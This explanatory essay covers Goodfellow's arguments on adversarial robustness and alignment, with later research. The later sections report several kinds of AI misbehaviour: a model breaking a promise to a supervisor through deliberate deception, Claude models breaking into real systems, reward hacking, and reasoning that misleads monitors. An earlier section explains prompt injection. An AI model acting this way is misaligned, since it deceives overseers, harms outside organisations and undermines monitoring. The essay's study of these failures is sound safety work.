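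Better accuracy only delays this. For the error rate to stay within 5% over the same 10,000 attempts, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Goodfellow thought that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would make more errors than that, because some inputs are ambiguous.

He then considered how a fixed model might avoid this attack. A model can choose its answer at random, using fixed probabilities for each input. But if the right answer isn't the most likely choice for some input, the attacker can repeat that input and succeed at least half the time. A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. This lowers the error rate, but a fixed rule would have to bring it to exactly zero. Goodfellow concluded that every fixed defence is a "sitting duck", and that a secure model must keep changing while it is in use.

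He proposed a memorization defence as a minimal example. The model stores every input it has seen and abstains if one is repeated, so an attacker can't push the error rate above its ordinary level. The attacker can still make the model abstain almost every time, but a spam filter can treat those messages as spam. If the model has to answer, it picks one of its k classes at random for a repeated input. The long-run error rate is then (k − 1)/k, or 50% with two classes and 90% with ten, so the defence helps little. It helps more against an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, because a random guess gives that answer only one time in k.

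Goodfellow himself said that the defence is easy to beat. An attacker can vary the input slightly so that it no longer counts as a repeat, or use a copy of the model to collect thousands of different mistakes offline and then use each one once. The filter would also abstain on innocent repeats, such as the second copy of a legitimate e-mail sent to two people. He offered the example only to prove that a changing defence can beat every fixed one against this attack. He considered dynamic models necessary but not sufficient. He expected a working defence to need several parts at once, perhaps including requests for human labels and limits on queries, and to show no benefit if any part was missing.

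How necessary guarantees are depends on the attacker. A guard may arrest someone who keeps turning up at a secure door in different disguises, so a low error rate is a deterrent there. Someone trying to get a fake video past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, and the one that passes becomes more credible for having passed. Repeated attempts also work poorly when the attacker needs one particular output out of a huge number, such as an exact sentence from a speech recogniser.

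In his slides, Goodfellow accused Gilmer and colleagues of using the test set attack "to argue against studying ML security". The accusation was unfair because their paper includes recommendations for security research. But he was right that their main answer to the attack, lowering the error rate, doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying.

### Worst-case safety and his doubts about it

In the same slides, Goodfellow explained why people concerned with AI safety should care about attackers: "Safety in the worst case implies safety in general." If a system behaves acceptably on every input an attacker could choose, it will also behave acceptably on the inputs that happen to arrive, and nobody has to predict what those will be. This is sound because the average case can't be worse than the worst case. But the guarantee covers only the inputs in the threat model, so a proof about one norm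 ball doesn't cover an apple in a mesh bag.

He added in brackets after this argument that he was "getting less enthusiastic about this approach over time", partly because security might turn out to involve hiding flaws more than removing them. He didn't elaborate, but his own proposals suggest what he may have meant. In 2018 he had said that if two models have the same volume of errors, the one whose mistakes are harder to find and less likely to be shared with other models is better for security. The memorization defence also leaves every mistake in place and only stops an attacker from using the same one twice.

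A hidden flaw can still do harm without an attacker. An ordinary user may run into it by chance, and a design program with full access to the model can follow the gradient to it. Blocking repeats also helps little when a single error is enough to cause harm, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian. So a system can be reasonably secure in this sense and still not be safe in general.

His other reason was that worst-case and average performance often trade off. Ensemble adversarial training, for example, cut one network's error rate under the strongest transferred attack from 51.2% to 33.4%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 22.0% to 24.2%. By Goodfellow's formula, the defence is worth using only if attackers supply more than 11% of the images, because below that the system makes more mistakes overall.

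This second doubt is easier to check, and it seems to have been right for the defences of the time. The first is closer to a conjecture. Adversarial training does remove some errors within the norm ball, so a defence can do more than hide flaws.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The norm-ball game is still unsolved. In 2018, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. Under the same limit on CIFAR-10, several strong entries scored between 63% and 66% in a March 2026 snapshot used by *Auto-ART* (2026). The leaderboard has also listed a 2023 model at 71.07%, which its developers trained with 50 million extra synthetic images. That is real progress, but CIFAR-10 contains only small pictures in ten categories,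 and the attacks can make only small changes to them.

The same 2023 model correctly classifies 93.27% of unaltered images. An ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues trained in 2018 reached 95%, so the loss in average accuracy looks modest by that standard. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses a tougher comparison, the best ordinary classifiers, to measure what it calls the hidden accuracy cost of robustness.

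With language models, the most pressing form of the problem is prompt injection. An AI agent that reads e-mails or web pages may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in the text, such as one to send private files somewhere. Such text is an adversarial example by Goodfellow's definition, and no norm ball limits what the stranger can write. His point about speech recognisers, that ordinary inputs rarely produce one exact output by chance, is little reassurance here because a hidden instruction can spell out what the attacker wants.

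Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against treating prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat anything entered there as data. NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection* explains that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because it handles both as text to continue. The agency concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. It also said prompt injection attacks might be worse, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

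The NCSC advises managing what it calls a "residual risk" through careful design and operation, which The Record notes might mean limiting what people use these systems for. For example, an agent that can't send files can't leak them, whatever it reads. But such limits also make the systems less capable, a drawback much like the one Goodfellow worried about in 2019. The agency pointed to one proposed safeguard whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

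## Whether robustness must come before alignment

In December 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues ran a workshop called *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. They wanted to know how to build learning systems that reliably do what their users intend, even in unforeseen situations. Goodfellow (2017) claimed in the slides for his talk there, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, that anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety will "probably need to solve the adversarial robustness problem first".

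The claim applies only to people who want a guarantee, not to developers who want a more useful product. Goodfellow thought alignment was also worth having to make products more useful.

### From image labels to agents

Goodfellow defined alignment as "learning and respecting human preferences". By this definition, image recognition is a small case of alignment, because the correct label for a photo is the one people prefer. So is sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. Researchers had therefore worked on alignment for decades without using the word, and could check their results. The models did well on ordinary inputs but badly under attack, so Goodfellow thought the methods were not yet reliable enough to make a system safe.

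By 2017, researchers were giving more human guidance to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. The original AlphaGo, a Go program, learned from human games before it improved by playing itself. OpenAI used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Goodfellow agreed that such guidance helped agents learn, but he asked whether it made them robust. An agent whose reward comes from a model of human preferences depends on the same kind of model as an image classifier.

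Goodfellow thought reward maximisation made the problem worse because it puts the model in the same position as an attack does. On one slide, he treated a classifier's estimate that people would call an image "airplane" as a reward to maximise. He concluded that high-level strategies will fail if the learned models they rely on are not robust.

An agent might not need to maximise anything, so Goodfellow also considered the easier goal of producing more of what people have liked before. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which he invented in 2014, do roughly this. One network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. He described this as a trick for getting more data about preferences, because the program can generate millions of images and treat them all as images people dislike. The best GANs of 2017 could produce images of spaniels, palaces and pizzas. He considered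 this better than the adversarial panda but "still not a satisfying safety mechanism". One GAN had learned to draw cats with symbols floating near them, presumably because so many cat pictures online have captions.

### Confidence and caution

Many alignment proposals rely on an agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. Goodfellow cited 2017 work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as an example. He objected that models often have much higher confidence in adversarial examples than in natural inputs they classify correctly.

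Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 to its owner if it has understood the owner correctly and −10 if it hasn't, and it estimates the probability that it has understood as p. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it asks first, the owner can veto a bad action, so the expected value is 10p. For any p above one half, asking is therefore better by 10(1 − p), minus any loss from the interruption.

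If a robot had the panda classifier's confidence levels, 60% before the attack and 99% after it, it would value asking at 4 before the attack and 0.1 after. With a penalty of 0.5 for interrupting, the robot would ask before the attack, even though its classification is correct, and proceed without asking after the attack, when its classification is wrong.

This objection holds for the networks of the time, but networks don't have to be overconfident. The RBF network in the 2014 experiments had almost no confidence in its mistakes. An agent built on something like it would often ask for help, though it would also be worse at ordinary tasks.

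### What a reward-maximiser would find

Goodfellow's comparison of reward maximisation to an attack raises the question of which attacks matter. He wrote in his 2019 slides that the norm ball "actually does model the first few steps" of gradient-based reward maximisation, then asked about later steps and other search methods. For example, a program that changes each colour value by 2/255 at a time reaches the common laboratory limit of 8/255 in four steps. After 50 steps in the same direction, it could have changed each value by 100/255, and a defence that works inside the norm ball might not help.

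He had already suggested in 2017 that alignment researchers define the problem by the "inputs that reward-maximizers will visit". That set leaves out some inputs in the norm ball and includes others outside it. A robot can't adjust each pixel of its camera image separately, so it can't carry out many laboratory attacks. But it can rearrange the room, which changes the image far more than the norm ball allows.

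Goodfellow also wanted a theory of what kinds of robustness are possible. He cited work by Justin Gilmer and colleagues suggesting that sufficiently accurate models might not be feasible. If such models aren't feasible, his claim becomes an argument against using alignment to guarantee safety at all.

### His reservations about alignment

Goodfellow used one slide to explain that he put "if" in his claim because he didn't want to imply that alignment was the only or best way to make AI safe. People have different values, and some have bad ones. Alignment also requires a program to model human preferences, which he called a black box. He thought this was less likely to succeed than building on a first principle, such as having little impact on the world or taking only reversible actions. He added that alignment may not be necessary, because people can coexist and cooperate without complete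 alignment.

Robustness can't fix bad values. An agent acting on a perfectly robust model of a cruel person's preferences would still do cruel things.

Low impact and reversibility are less exempt from Goodfellow's argument than he suggested. A cleaning robot limited to reversible actions must predict which actions it can undo. If a learned model makes that prediction, a robot searching for the most rewarding reversible action will tend to find actions that the model wrongly classifies as reversible. His claim therefore seems to apply to any safety method that depends on a learned model. The comparison with human cooperation also has limits, because people have roughly similar abilities and can punish one another. It is a better fit for AI systems that people can still control than for systems far more capable than any person.

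### The models that train and check other models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is more specific about which models need to be robust. It distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from "helper" systems that train or check it. FAR.AI was more worried about the helpers, because a vulnerable helper can leave the main system misaligned, while an aligned main system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, particularly if it can repair itself.

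FAR.AI rated several alignment plans by whether the main system would be able to exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to. The ratings are subjective:

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
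| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then improvement by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for auditing a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper supplies the training signal, so training pushes the main system towards the helper's mistakes. These two cases also best fit Goodfellow's argument. Imitation is safer because training rewards the system only for matching examples, but it limits the system to roughly human ability.

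Adversarial training is a small example of training a network with a weak helper, in this case the program that generates attacks. FAR.AI cited gradient masking as a way for a main system to score well with such a helper without improving.

An auditing tool that developers use only once, at the end of training, puts much less pressure on the main system. But if an expensive system fails the check, developers will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon it. Suppose a faulty system has a 2% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts. Its chance of passing at least once in 35 attempts is about 51%. This resembles Goodfellow's test set attack, with the developers unintentionally in the attacker's role.

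More capable helpers might be more robust, but KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than people, is evidence that capability isn't enough. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later opponent won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, where 2,048 are enough for strongly superhuman play. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because their designers build them to withstand opponents.

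In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of researchers solving robustness before transformative AI, roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It guessed that there was a 45% chance they would solve it later and a 35% chance they never would. Solving robustness required only that nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. If Goodfellow's claim is right, these guesses imply an 80% chance that alignment won't be able to guarantee safety when transformative AI arrives.

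Goodfellow and FAR.AI differ most over what to do about this. FAR.AI preferred to look for "fault tolerant" alignment methods, which would work even if their components were vulnerable. If such methods exist, Goodfellow was wrong to conclude that high-level strategies will fail whenever their components are weak. Engineers often make reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, if three checkers each miss 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time.

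Neural networks are hard to make independent because they tend to make the same mistakes, which is why averaging twelve of them gave so little protection in the 2014 paper. Checks of different kinds, such as a learned monitor and a fixed limit on which files an agent can open, should share fewer weaknesses. FAR.AI acknowledged that fault-tolerant alignment needed more work, so the approach was a possible way around Goodfellow's claim but not yet a counterexample.

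### When the system aims at the wrong thing

Goodfellow's definition of alignment included respecting people's preferences as well as learning them, but image classifiers test only whether a system can learn them. A system might learn what people want and still do something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested language models for one failure of this kind. A "reward-seeking" model does what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, to reward. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically, so Højmark and colleagues separated the grader's preferences from the developers'. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents about a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI executives who want honesty,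 and another copy on documents with those preferences reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

They applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool and then needed that tool to finish its work.

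| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke it when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before the extra training, so its behaviour changed because it believed the grader valued honesty. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the model called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning and then carried it out.

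The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller or uncertain on some other tests. Still, the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, and the transcript shows that a model can understand its developers' wishes and act against them.

A more robust grader might not solve this problem. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader gets a high reward, so training cannot penalise its strategy. Even a perfect grader would only make the model behave well while it expected to be graded, and its behaviour could change once it believed nobody was checking.

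A defender of Goodfellow could reply that the graders in the o3 run may have rewarded finished code without checking how the model produced it, and that training reinforced behavior that exploited this gap. A grader that scored every possible action correctly would have discouraged the broken promises, but it would have to account for everything people care about, and building one is a large part of alignment. If "robustness" includes building such a grader, the claim that it must come first is close to true by definition. The claim is more informative if robustness means correct outputs on inputs that someone has chosen to cause mistakes, but it then leaves out models that can identify what people want and still disregard it.

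*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines another failure that occurred without a deliberate attack. In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to biased reasoning, in which the models misread or ignored signs that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

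The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan. When they gave it stronger evidence that the target was real, it acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often. It gave up its original route only when they added an unambiguous statement that the host was on the live internet.

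Mythos 5 often recognised that the target might be real and continued anyway, whereas the classifier in the panda example was wrong only because it failed to recognise the animal.

Weak graders may still help to create this sort of behaviour. Anthropic found no definitive cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training. But it suspected that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training, was the main reason some models tried to leave their test environments more often than others. Researchers deliberately trained one Claude model to reward hack, and it attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Højmark and colleagues found a similar link in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Training it to cheat on coding tests increased the average effect of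 the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Fixing exploitable graders could therefore improve a model's aims as well as its scores.

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Yet Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions. Reasoning can evidently mislead a monitor even when nobody designed it to, much as a surrogate model can overrate a car design without anyone trying to fool it.

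Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs in a simulated version of the tests, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the program running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. But Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Developers can thus improve alignment while adversarial robustness remains unsolved. This is compatible with Goodfellow's claim, because a model that still takes a severely harmful action in 31% of these runs has no guarantee of safety.

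### What he has said about long-term risk

In an April 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Goodfellow called security against people who want to interfere with machine learning or control it "one of the most important things researchers today could solve". He was most concerned about uses of AI that nobody had thought of yet, perhaps 20 years ahead. He said that people asked about phone security in 2002 similarly couldn't have anticipated everything phones would later do.

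The danger in that answer comes from people taking control of AI systems, whereas in the 2017 talk a reward-maximising agent could cause trouble without an outside attacker. Goodfellow told Fridman that he had first seen adversarial examples mainly as evidence of a big problem with machine learning, but now saw them more as a security liability than as proof of a flaw that humans don't share. He also expected artificial general intelligence to need a great deal of computation and agents with a wide variety of experiences, but he didn't connect this to a forecast of when it would arrive.

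Goodfellow has said little publicly about extinction risk. In 2023, when he was a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists him among the notable signatories and says the organisation verified signatures by e-mail or personal contact. The statement doesn't give a probability of extinction or describe how it might happen, so his signature is evidence that he took the risk seriously in 2023, but not that he thought adversarial examples would contribute to it.
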